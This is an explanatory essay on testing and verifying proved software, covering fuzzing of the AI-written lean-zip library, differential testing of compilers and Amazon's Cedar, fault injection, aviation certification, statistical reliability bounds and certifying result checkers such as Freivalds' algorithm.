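The test of lean-zip in April 2026 shows what fuzzing can find around proved code. AI agents wrote this compression library and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author gave the library to a Claude agent after removing the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not learn that the code was proved and give up early. The author also removed an optional link to an older C compression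 library.

Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, gzip decompression and compression. The fuzzers started from 359 sample files. To detect failures, Claude built versions of the program with sanitizers, added checks that report invalid memory accesses, including those that would otherwise do no visible harm.

In 105,823,818 executions, the fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the program but no memory faults in the proved code. The absence of memory faults is partly due to the Lean language, which normally requires either a proof or a run-time check that an array access is within bounds. A sanitizer also would not detect a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes, so the result is weaker evidence for the compression theorem than it looks.

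The one memory fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit processor keeps only the last 64 bits of such a sum, so the total starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. With n at its largest possible value, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum becomes:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the processor stores as 23

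The runtime then requested 23 bytes of memory, too few even for the bookkeeping, and tried to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the file into that space. The file's contents overwrote the adjacent memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could cause this by giving its compressed size as the largest number the field can hold.

Only the 24 largest values of n make the sum wrap around. A fuzzer that chose sizes uniformly at random would need nearly 8 × 10¹⁷ attempts on average to hit one, so good fuzzers try extreme values much more often than uniform sampling would.

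The second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which has no theorems. The parser took the compressed size from the file's header and tried to read that many bytes without checking that number against the file's length. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The same unchecked number triggers both bugs, so one comparison in the parser would have protected lean-zip's users from both, but other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime.

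*Lean 4.29.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, records the repair of the runtime, dated 14 April. Lean's developers also added checks to the other places where the runtime calculates how much memory to request, so a future overflow there should crash the program instead of corrupting memory. A crash is clearly better for a program that unpacks files, but for a shutdown program it is still a failure unless something else then cuts off the fuel.

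### Comparing compilers

Almost every proof about source code relies on a compiler, and fuzzing alone tests compilers poorly because their worst bugs don't cause crashes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used differential testing instead. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each of which prints a checksum of its global variables' final values. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If two checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which.

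The comparison is valid only if the program has a single correct result. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets the compiler choose among several options in 52 more. To avoid these, Csmith builds each program piece by piece. At each point it randomly picks a construct that its grammar allows, such as a loop, an assignment or a function call, and analyses it for problems such as a pointer to a variable that no longer exists. If it finds one, it discards the piece and tries again. Where the analysis is not enough, as with arithmetic overflow, Csmith adds a run-time check to the generated program.

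Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, miscompiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 was treated as larger. The shutdown program depends on this kind of comparison. Some engineers switch off a compiler's optimisations as a precaution, but 4 of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisations off.

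CompCert, the proved compiler, had six wrong-code bugs in its unproved front end. For example, it compiled −1 <= (1 && x) to 0 (false). The right-hand side can only be 0 or 1, so the result should always be 1 (true).

Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field cannot hold a number below −32,768. The proof allowed this because the model left out the limit. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject such numbers, and it did. With an assembler that lacked this check, the proof would still have held, but the protection would have been lost.

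The team spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. This is strong evidence that the proved optimisations are correct, but only for the parts of C that Csmith generated. Csmith then left out floating-point numbers, strings and recursion, among other things, so the result is not evidence that CompCert correctly compiles a shutdown program that averages its temperatures in floating point.

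Differential testing would also miss an error that all the compilers shared. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most bugs occur where a compiler works on its internal form of the program, which differs greatly between compilers.

### Testing ordinary code against a proved model

In differential testing, one of the two implementations can be a model with proved properties. Amazon does this with Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team modelled Cedar in 1,673 lines of Lean and proved theorems about the model, such as that a rule forbidding a request always overrides a rule permitting it. Customers use a separate Rust program of 15,693 lines, which has no proof. The team chose not to deploy compiled Lean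 because Lean has fewer libraries and programmers than Rust, and judged that the tools for proving Rust code directly were not ready.

Fuzzers generate rules, data and requests and give them to both the model and the Rust program. If the answers differ, one of the two has a bug. The model is fast enough for this, with a median of 6 microseconds per decision compared with 10 for the Rust program. Each kind of test runs for six hours a day, which is enough time for most of them to cover millions of inputs.

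The team uses property-based testing for the parts of Cedar that have no model, such as the parser that reads rules written as text. One test generates a rule, prints it as text, parses the text and checks that the result matches the original rule.

| What the tests check | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Rust program and Lean model make the same decision | 6 |
| Rust and Lean versions of the validator agree | 4 |
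| Printing and then parsing a rule returns the same rule | 6 |
| Formatting and then parsing a rule returns the same rule | 2 |
| Rules that pass the validator never cause type errors | 3 |
| The parser survives random bytes | 0 |

The tests found these 21 bugs, and work on the proofs found four more, all in the validator, which checks rules for errors before anyone uses them. One of the four made the validator run forever on some inputs. Random tests had missed it because such inputs are extremely rare, but the team could not prove that the validator always terminates until it fixed the bug. Testing also found the three bugs in the validator's main guarantee before the team had finished proving that guarantee, which saved the team some attempts to prove something false.

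When the two programs disagree, the model may be wrong, so these tests check the specification as well as the code. Cedar's model wrongly rejected the valid internet address "::". In another case, the two programs measured string length in different units, and the team eventually dropped the feature because it would have confused users.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generators almost never produced, three needed badly formed inputs that the generators were not designed to produce, and three were in functions that no test called.

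If a test generator creates rules, data and requests independently, most rules refer to things that don't exist, and the tests mainly exercise the error handling. Cedar's generators therefore first create a description of the data, then data that fits it, then matching rules and requests. Even so, 35.5 percent of the conditions in one generator's rules were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced this to 9.7 percent. Measuring the share of code lines that the tests execute would not have revealed this weakness, because tests can reach every line and still consist mostly of uninteresting cases.

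The shutdown program poses a similar problem for test generators. If a generator picks readings evenly between 0 and 4,095 and L is 2,000, about half the readings are above the limit. Nearly every test would trigger a shutdown within the first second, and none would include a year of normal readings followed by a slow rise.

Amazon has also used differential testing to check the specification of a proved program. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe a replacement for the engine that decides, more than a billion times a second, whether to allow requests to Amazon's cloud services. They wrote the new engine in Dafny and proved that it met a specification of how the old one behaved. They could therefore use the old engine as the oracle, and comparing it with an early version of the specification on generated inputs revealed 13 differences.

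The team then used shadow testing, running the new engine alongside the old one on live requests while customers continued to receive the old engine's answers. This exposed seven more mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification and none by the proofs or tools. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ live samples. Shadow testing cannot reveal a mistake that the new engine shares with the old one.

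The plant's engineers could do the same by connecting the new shutdown computer to the sensor but not to the valve. They would soon see any needless shutdown commands. But the vessel may not overheat for years, so shadow testing would rarely show whether the computer acts when it should.

### Fuzzing the verification tools

The tools that produce and check proofs are large programs that have bugs too. Donaldson describes how researchers tested Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, on programs generated by Csmith. They found fifty bugs, which Frama-C's developers fixed. Frama-C also detected undefined behaviour in some of the generated programs that Csmith should have avoided.

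Other researchers, including Donaldson, have fuzzed Dafny's verifier and compiler. Chakarov and colleagues had written their own Dafny-to-Java compiler, so they compared it with the standard compilers on random programs and fixed multiple bugs.

To fuzz a verifier, testers need statements whose truth they already know. Donaldson's group built a tool called Equifuzz to test the commercial programs that chip designers use to check that two versions of a circuit are equivalent. Equifuzz generates a complicated design known to be equivalent to a trivial one, such as one that always outputs 5. If the checker reports that the two designs differ, it has failed to prove something true, which is a completeness bug. The checker's explanation often includes the incorrect output value, perhaps 7. The testers then use the checker to try to prove that the design always outputs 7. If the proof succeeds,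 the checker has proved something false, which is a soundness bug. Soundness bugs are much more serious because designers rely on these checkers when they approve a chip for manufacture. Equifuzz found bugs of both kinds in major commercial checkers.

Proof checkers need testing too. The Linux kernel lets users load small programs after checking that they are safe, and researchers have extended this so that users can supply a proof when the kernel's own analysis is too crude. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (*Keel*, 2026) found 13 bugs in the unproved checker for these proofs while formalising it. The checker accepted some proof steps without examining them, and forged proofs could get unsafe programs into the kernel.

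Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement that has been proved correct, and compared the two checkers on 64 million generated proofs and a smaller set of 1,891 others. In the smaller set, the new checker accepted every proof that the old one accepted, plus 16 valid ones that the old one rejected. It also rejected the forged proofs. The new checker's correctness proof still relies on the C compiler and on a small program that prints the proved code as C, so running the compiled checker also tests those parts.

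Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice. Monniaux and Boulmé had a similar doubt about CompCert. The caution about proofs found by an AI applies here too.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fuzzing and differential testing mostly vary the program's inputs, whereas in fault injection, testers damage the system or its surroundings and observe the result. The damage usually breaks one of the proof's assumptions, so the theorem no longer applies and testers have to judge the result against the safety requirements. Fonseca and colleagues found several of their bugs by injecting faults into the network and the disk.

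*Arguzz* (2025) compares fault injection with metamorphic testing on zkVMs, systems like SP1 that produce cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The two methods found eleven bugs in three zkVMs. Metamorphic testing found all eight completeness bugs, in which the system could not handle a correct run. Fault injection found all three soundness bugs, in which the system could accept evidence for an incorrect run. A missing check has no visible effect on an honest run and shows up only when the run is corrupted.

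This matters for any safety mechanism that rarely has to act. An alarm for a frozen sensor looks the same on a normal day whether or not it works, so the engineers should hold the reading at 180 with the burner on and see whether the alarm goes off. They could also unplug the sensor, restart the computer halfway through a pass, change a bit of L in memory, or load the processor with enough other work that passes of the loop start late. They should write down the required response before each test, so that they aren't tempted to accept whatever the system does.

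Some of these tests can use a simulator, but the timing and electrical ones need the installed computer, sensor and valve. The technician's test, which heats the sensor and times the fuel cut-off, is the only one so far that covers the whole path. If overheating the sensor is impractical, the technician can feed an artificial signal into the cable, but this leaves the sensor untested. Physical tests are also slow. A team could do about fifty ten-minute tests in a working day, while lean-zip's fuzzers averaged more than 1,500 executions a second.

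### What aviation rules let a proof replace

Aircraft makers have had to agree with regulators on how much testing a proof can replace. Their software standard is DO-178C, published in 2011, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. Under the previous version of the standard, a proof could add to the required tests but not normally replace them. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain how DO-178C changed this rule.

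The standard separates high-level requirements, such as "the program never enters this error state", from low-level ones, such as what a single function computes from its inputs. For both, developers must verify how the software behaves with normal and abnormal inputs. DO-333 lets them do this with proofs instead of tests. If a proof is about source code, they must also show that the proved property still holds in the compiled program.

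Developers who rely on tests must measure which parts of the code the tests executed. The measurement can reveal weak tests, missing requirements and code that serves no purpose. A proof doesn't execute the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other activities. The examples here apply them to the shutdown program.

| Activity | On the plant |
|---|---|
| Show that every requirement is fully verified and every assumption justified | Prove the formulas, and measure that a pass really begins every 0.1 seconds |
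| Show that the set of requirements is complete | Check that the specification fixes the command for every possible input, including a missing reading |
| Show that outputs depend only on the intended inputs | Confirm that no message from the office network can influence the command |
| Find code that no requirement calls for | Search for a forgotten test mode that disables the shutdown |

The last activity needs human review or another method that isn't formal. Moy and Ledinot also point out that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement.

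Even after a correctness proof, developers still test the software and hardware together. These tests are among the overlapping activities that give them confidence in the compiler's output, since few teams make the effort to certify the compiler itself.

Airbus used proofs to replace some tests of individual functions in critical software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes a function's requirements as preconditions and postconditions, writes the function in C, and gives both to a proof tool. Airbus also analyses the compiled code to show that the compiler preserved the proved properties. Its high-level requirements are in ordinary language, so it still tests how the parts work together, including their timing and interaction with the hardware. Moy and Ledinot report that total effort fell despite the extra analysis, mainly because maintenance became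 easier.

Dassault applied proofs to the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. The proofs were meant to show that a few hundred internal conditions, mostly limits on the size of a number, hold even when the inputs are abnormal. An automatic analysis of the possible range of each value proved about 85 percent of them, and other provers handled the rest. Setting this up took one person roughly a month, about as long as the manual check it replaced. The first release therefore saved no time, but each later one saved about a month of work.

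These figures come from people at the two manufacturers, a research institute and two companies that develop verification tools, so they are unlikely to understate the benefits. Dassault's experience is also limited evidence about testing, because the company had already decided that testing these conditions would be costly and inconclusive, and the proofs replaced an analysis that engineers had done by hand. Dassault still tests the flight controls with pilots and real hardware in the loop. Moy and Ledinot note that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code, and a pilot can notice that an aircraft responds badly even when its software meets the requirements.

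## How many tests support how strong a claim

Most of the tests described so far aim to find faults. Tests can also measure reliability if engineers draw them at random from the situations that will arise in use. For a system like the plant's shutdown software, the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 and the plant overheats once every ten years, the shutdown will fail when needed about once in 10,000 years.

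### Counting failure-free demands

Let p be the probability of failure on demand. A system passes one demand with probability 1 − p and, if the tests are independent, n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want enough tests that a system as bad as p would probably have failed at least one of them. For confidence c, they choose n so that such a system would pass every test with a probability of at most 1 − c:

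(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests, rounded up to a whole number:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

To claim with 95 percent confidence that the probability of failure per test is at most p = 0.001, engineers need n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, rounded up to 2,995 tests without a failure. For 99 percent confidence they need 4,603. When p is small, n is close to 3/p for 95 percent and 4.6/p for 99 percent, so claiming a failure probability one tenth as large takes about ten times as many tests.

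| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Tests for 95% | Tests for 99% | Time for 95% at fifty physical tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 6 working days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 60 working days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | More than 2 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | About 24 years |

A simulator can be much faster. Engineers put the computer that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*).

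### Conditions behind the formula

The formula holds only if the test demands follow the same distribution as real ones, the tests are independent, the oracle catches every failure, and the installed program is the one that passed. Any of these conditions can be false even when every test passes.

Bishop and Povyakalo show how much a bound based on testing depends on the assumed mix of demands. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, which supports a bound of about 0.001 on the probability of failure per demand, at 95 percent confidence. One class is expected to make up only 0.2 percent of demands, so it gets six tests. A system that failed on 39 percent of demands in that class would still pass all six about one time in twenty, so the bound for that class is only 0.39. If the class turns out to make up 10.2 percent of real demands, the bound for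 the whole system becomes 0.39 × 0.102, or about 0.04, forty times the original. Adding 300 tests of the rare class lowers the bound to 0.0022, and adding 300 tests to every class restores it to 0.001.

At the plant, the rare class might be a sudden jump in temperature. The engineers may have little idea how often this will happen, so they should run many more tests of it than its estimated frequency would call for.

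Independence between tests is easier to defend for a protection system than for most software. Bishop and Povyakalo argue that a reactor's protection system normally resets after each shutdown, so one demand does not affect the next. But restarting the shutdown computer before each test makes the tests less like real use, where the computer may have been running for years when the vessel overheats. Such tests would miss a counter that overflows after eight months, while a proof that uses an invariant would cover this case.

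If an imperfect oracle misses failures at random, it weakens the claim in proportion. If it detects only half of them, 2,995 clean tests support a claim of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it always misses one type of failure, such as the slow valve, no number of tests will reveal that type.

### One failure in a billion hours

A flight-control computer works continuously, so its requirement is a failure rate per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the best-known figure, less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for equipment on airliners. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at exactly that rate, they note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

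For a constant failure rate λ, the chance of running t hours without failure is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ, which is about three billion failure-free hours when λ is 10^(−9) per hour. One computer would need about 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand computers running in parallel would need about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

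Reliability growth models use the history of failures and repairs to predict how reliable a program will be after the next repair. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and removing the rarer ones that remain improves the program only slightly.

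Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept weaker requirements or stop trying to establish such reliability by experiment. Experiments also can't show whether formal verification or backup versions of a program work better at this level, because nobody could run them for long enough.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the system will last another t hours. To give even odds that a system will last a billion hours, the observer therefore needs to see it run for a billion hours without failure, or have very strong grounds for confidence before the test begins.

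Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. The shutdown software is such a system. If the plant overheats once in ten years, or 87,660 hours, then one failed shutdown in a billion hours corresponds to a probability of failure on demand of about 1 in 11,400. Demonstrating this at 95 percent confidence takes roughly 34,000 tests, which a simulator running one demand a second would finish in under ten hours. The calculation leaves out needless shutdowns and assumes the engineers know how often the plant overheats.

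Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their message still valid after 20 years, but noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, doubts about the test equipment and the oracle limit the claim more than the number of tests does. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being credited with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence about it.

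### Adding a proof to the tests

The test-count formula uses only the test results, and it doesn't give the probability that the claim is true. Confidence of 95 percent means only that a system with a failure probability of p or higher would have passed the tests at most 5 percent of the time. To work out how likely the claim is, an assessor needs to start with a prior belief about p and update it with the test results using Bayes' theorem.

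A proof can justify believing that a program is probably perfect, meaning that it contains no fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that methods for avoiding faults, or proving their absence, are evidence that a program is perfect, not that it has some particular failure rate. The probability of imperfection, which is the chance that the program does contain such a fault, is above zero even for a proved program, because its specification or assumptions may be wrong.

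Suppose an assessor has gone through the shutdown program's list of assumptions and is 90 percent sure that it is perfect. The assessor thinks that, if it is not, it fails once in 1,000 demands. It then passes 3,000 random demands. A perfect program would certainly do so, while the imperfect one would do so with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0497. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of imperfection:

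(0.1 × 0.0497) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0497) ≈ 0.0055

The assessor's belief in imperfection has fallen from 10 percent to about 0.55 percent.

Now suppose that an imperfect program would fail only once in 100,000 demands. It would pass 3,000 tests with probability 0.970, almost as reliably as a perfect one, so the results hardly help to tell the two apart:

(0.1 × 0.970) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.970) ≈ 0.097

The belief in imperfection falls only from 10 percent to 9.7 percent. It would take about 300,000 tests to bring it down to 0.55 percent. On the other hand, so rare a fault does less harm. The chance that the next demand fails is the belief in imperfection multiplied by the imperfect program's failure probability:

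| If imperfect, the program fails once in | Chance that it passes 3,000 tests | Belief in imperfection afterwards | Chance that the next demand fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 demands | 5.0% | 0.55% | 1 in 182,000 |
| 3,000 demands | 36.8% | 3.9% | 1 in 76,000 |
| 10,000 demands | 74.1% | 7.6% | 1 in 131,000 |
| 100,000 demands | 97.0% | 9.7% | 1 in 1,030,000 |

Without a proof, an assessor who started by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next demand at about 1 in 3,000. The proof therefore supports a much stronger claim here, but only if the 90 percent is justified.

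That figure is hard to justify. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all n of its past projects. An observer with no prior opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes eight successes to reach 90 percent. Success here would mean that a proved program had no critical fault, which is hard to know. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three proved systems they examined, though not all the bugs were critical. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

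### Conservative Bayesian inference

Estimating how often an imperfect program would fail is even harder. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that you can't infer anything about a program's failure rate from learning that its proof is wrong. The rate could be very high or very low. The assessor in the example had no real basis for choosing 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100,000.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which does not require the assessor to choose a complete set of prior beliefs. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "90 percent sure that the program is perfect". The method then considers every complete set of beliefs consistent with that statement, updates each with the test results, and reports the least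 favourable answer.

In the example, the least favourable imperfect program fails about once in 2,900 demands, close to the rate in the second row of the table. The tests would probably have exposed a program that failed much more often, and one that failed much less often would be less dangerous. The assessor can therefore put the chance of failure on the next demand at no more than about 1 in 76,000, without guessing how often an imperfect program would fail.

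*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method. Its solution gives the worst-case chance that a program will handle any chosen number of future demands without failing. The solution can incorporate beliefs about several ranges of failure probability, and it works even when some tests have failed.

Salako and Muhammad measured how much a convenient assumption can inflate a claim. If every failure probability is equally likely at the start, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99 percent chance of surviving the next 46. They then kept only the probability that this starting belief assigned to each of three ranges of failure probability, and looked for the worst case. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they drew the line between the upper two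 ranges. Most of the original claim's apparent strength came from details of the starting belief that an assessor would struggle to defend.

These calculations still assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied what happens when an assessor is not quite sure of that. Their model has two unknowns, the probability of failure on demand and the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. The tests are independent if the two are equal and positively correlated if the second is larger, in which case successes and failures come in runs.

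They considered assessors who gave a 5 percent chance to positive correlation between test results and wanted confidence that the program fails less than once in 10,000 demands. As clean tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. It fell because of the extreme case in which every test has the same result as the first. In that case, a program that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing any number of tests. After enough clean tests, this explains the results better than independent tests with any small but non-zero failure probability. In practice, every test might pass because the tests are all easy or because the oracle misses failures.

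A proof changes this result by giving engineers reason to believe the program may be perfect. In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) showed that more clean tests then no longer undermine confidence, because perfection would also explain an endless run of successes. But confidence does not reach 100 percent. For the shutdown program, with a 90 percent belief in perfection and a 5 percent belief in misleading tests, confidence in the bound levels off at 0.9/0.95, or about 95 percent. Another million tests of the same kind would not help, so the engineers would do better to check the tests themselves, for instance by running a deliberately broken program to see whether the oracle reports its failures.

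### After a failure or a change

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that the natural response to a failed test, repairing the fault and restarting the same test from zero, is not always cautious because it ignores the earlier failure. With enough attempts, even a bad program will pass. For example, a program that fails on average once in 500 demands has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing 4,603 demands without failure on any one attempt.

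Their alternative is to keep counting and give the repair no credit, as if the program were no better than before. To be 99 percent sure that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the team then needs the following totals:

| Failures so far | Total demands required, including the failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
| 3 | 10,041 |

(The first figure is one lower than the formula's 4,603 because Littlewood and Wright use Bayes' theorem with every failure probability equally likely at the start.)

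If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired program must pass another 5,635 demands, more than the original test required. If it comes on demand 4,000, only 2,635 remain. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rule does not account for a repair that adds a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. A sensible precaution is therefore to require the larger of the remaining number from the table and a full 4,603 new demands.

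For a proved program, a critical failure also shows that the tested version was not perfect. Salako and Muhammad show that if the assessor's only stated belief was 90 percent confidence in perfection, the worst-case chance of surviving the next demand then drops to zero and stays there however many successes follow. The assessor has stated nothing else to rule out a program that almost always fails, so any useful claim requires justifying further beliefs about how bad an imperfect program could be.

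Before setting a new figure for the repaired program, the engineers should find out which assumption or requirement was wrong. If the specification left out the case of a frozen sensor, for example, it may have left out other cases too. A new proof against the corrected specification would then probably deserve less than 90 percent confidence.

After a change made for some other reason, such as a new display, the installed program is also no longer the one that was tested. The engineers need to recheck the proof for the new version and repeat the tests. They can reuse the old demands if the developers did not use them when making the change. Otherwise the program may have been fitted to those demands, and the engineers need new ones. The old results still count if a theorem shows that the two compiled programs issue the same commands at the same times for every sequence of readings. Without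 such a theorem, a team that needs 60 working days for its tests and updates the software every month will never finish them.

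## Checking each result as it is produced

A team that often changes its software can sometimes avoid repeating all its tests and proofs by checking each answer instead of the program. The program returns evidence with its answer, and a small checker that has been proved correct accepts or rejects the answer. Namjoshi and Zuck (2025) point out in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* that such a checker depends only on the specification, so one checker works for every program that does the same job. The team can therefore rewrite its program without changing the checker or its proof.

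Suppose a program receives the numbers 1,071 and 462 and returns 21 as their greatest common divisor. A checker can easily confirm that 21 divides both numbers, but not that no larger number does. The program therefore also returns −3 and 7, because:

(−3 × 1,071) + (7 × 462) = 21

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger than 21. The checker needs only a little arithmetic, and it doesn't matter how the program found −3 and 7.

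### What acceptance and rejection mean

Write x for the input, y for the answer and w for the evidence, which computer scientists call a witness or certificate. The theorem about the checker is then:

*For all x, y and w, if the checker accepts (x, y, w), then y is a correct answer for x.*

This property is called soundness, and it holds however badly the program behaves. But it doesn't guarantee an answer. The program may crash, run forever or attach faulty evidence to a correct answer, and a checker that rejected everything would still be sound. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) accepts this limit for a set of proved checkers written by AI agents, because rejecting a correct certificate makes a checker less useful but not unsound.

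The specification can still be too weak. If a checker for a sorting program confirms only that the output is in order, a program that always returns a list of zeros will pass. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same elements as the input. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) adds that the checker needs its own copy of the input, or the input must be protected in some other way, because a faulty program might alter the input to match its answer.

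The code that acts on a checker's verdict can also contain errors. In an early version of one of Philipp's checkers, swapping two exit commands made it print "verified" for every rejected answer, and the altered program still passed verification. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of exit command.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Some checkers need no evidence besides the answer, provided they can make random choices. The best-known example, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, checks the product of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers).

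Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Suppose a program returns C as the product. The checker fills a column x with n random 0s and 1s and compares A(Bx) with Cx. This requires three products of a matrix and a column, each of which takes n² multiplications.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 in place of 50. If x is (1, 1), then Bx is (11, 15), A(Bx) is (41, 93) and Cx is (41, 94), so the checker rejects the answer. If x is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the checker misses the error, as it also does for (0, 0), so two of the four possible columns expose it.

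The general argument uses the difference D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dx is then d times xⱼ, plus terms that don't involve xⱼ. Changing xⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by d, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, while a correct product always passes.

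Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. One round of checking takes 3 million, so 20 rounds take 60 million, or 6 percent of the billion. The chance that a wrong product passes all 20 rounds is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million.

This bound holds for every pair of matrices and every wrong answer, so unlike the bounds from random testing, it doesn't require an estimate of which inputs will occur in use. However, the program must not be able to predict x, since it could then return a wrong C that passes the check. The arithmetic must also be exact, because rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even when the program has worked properly, and a checker that tolerates small differences may miss small errors.

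*On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) notes that nobody has found a check comparably fast to Freivalds' algorithm that makes no random choices. Fixed checksums are fast but fail to detect infinitely many patterns of errors, according to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017).

*Maverick* (2026) discusses Freivalds' check for language-model calculations that a user delegates to another computer. If the random numbers come from a finite number system with many elements instead of 0 and 1, the chance of missing an error in one round is at most 1 divided by the number of elements. A successful check means the other computer multiplied correctly, not that the model's answer is true. The method saves no work on a single product of a matrix and a column, because checking it takes about as much work as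 computing it.

### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a general theory of checkers that use random choices. Their checker can run the program on other inputs and use the results as evidence about the answer being checked. With high probability, it accepts if the program is right on every input and rejects if the answer being checked is wrong. If that answer is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject.

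A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, gives the example of deciding whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the names of their nodes. If they are, the program can return a list matching the nodes of G to those of H, which is easy to check. If the program answers that they differ, the checker secretly picks G or H at random, shuffles the names of its nodes, and asks the program whether the result matches G. If the networks differ, a correct program answers yes exactly when the checker picked G. If they are the same, the shuffled network does not reveal which one the checker picked, so the program is right only half the time. Twenty rounds again reduce the chance of a wrong acceptance to less than one in a million.

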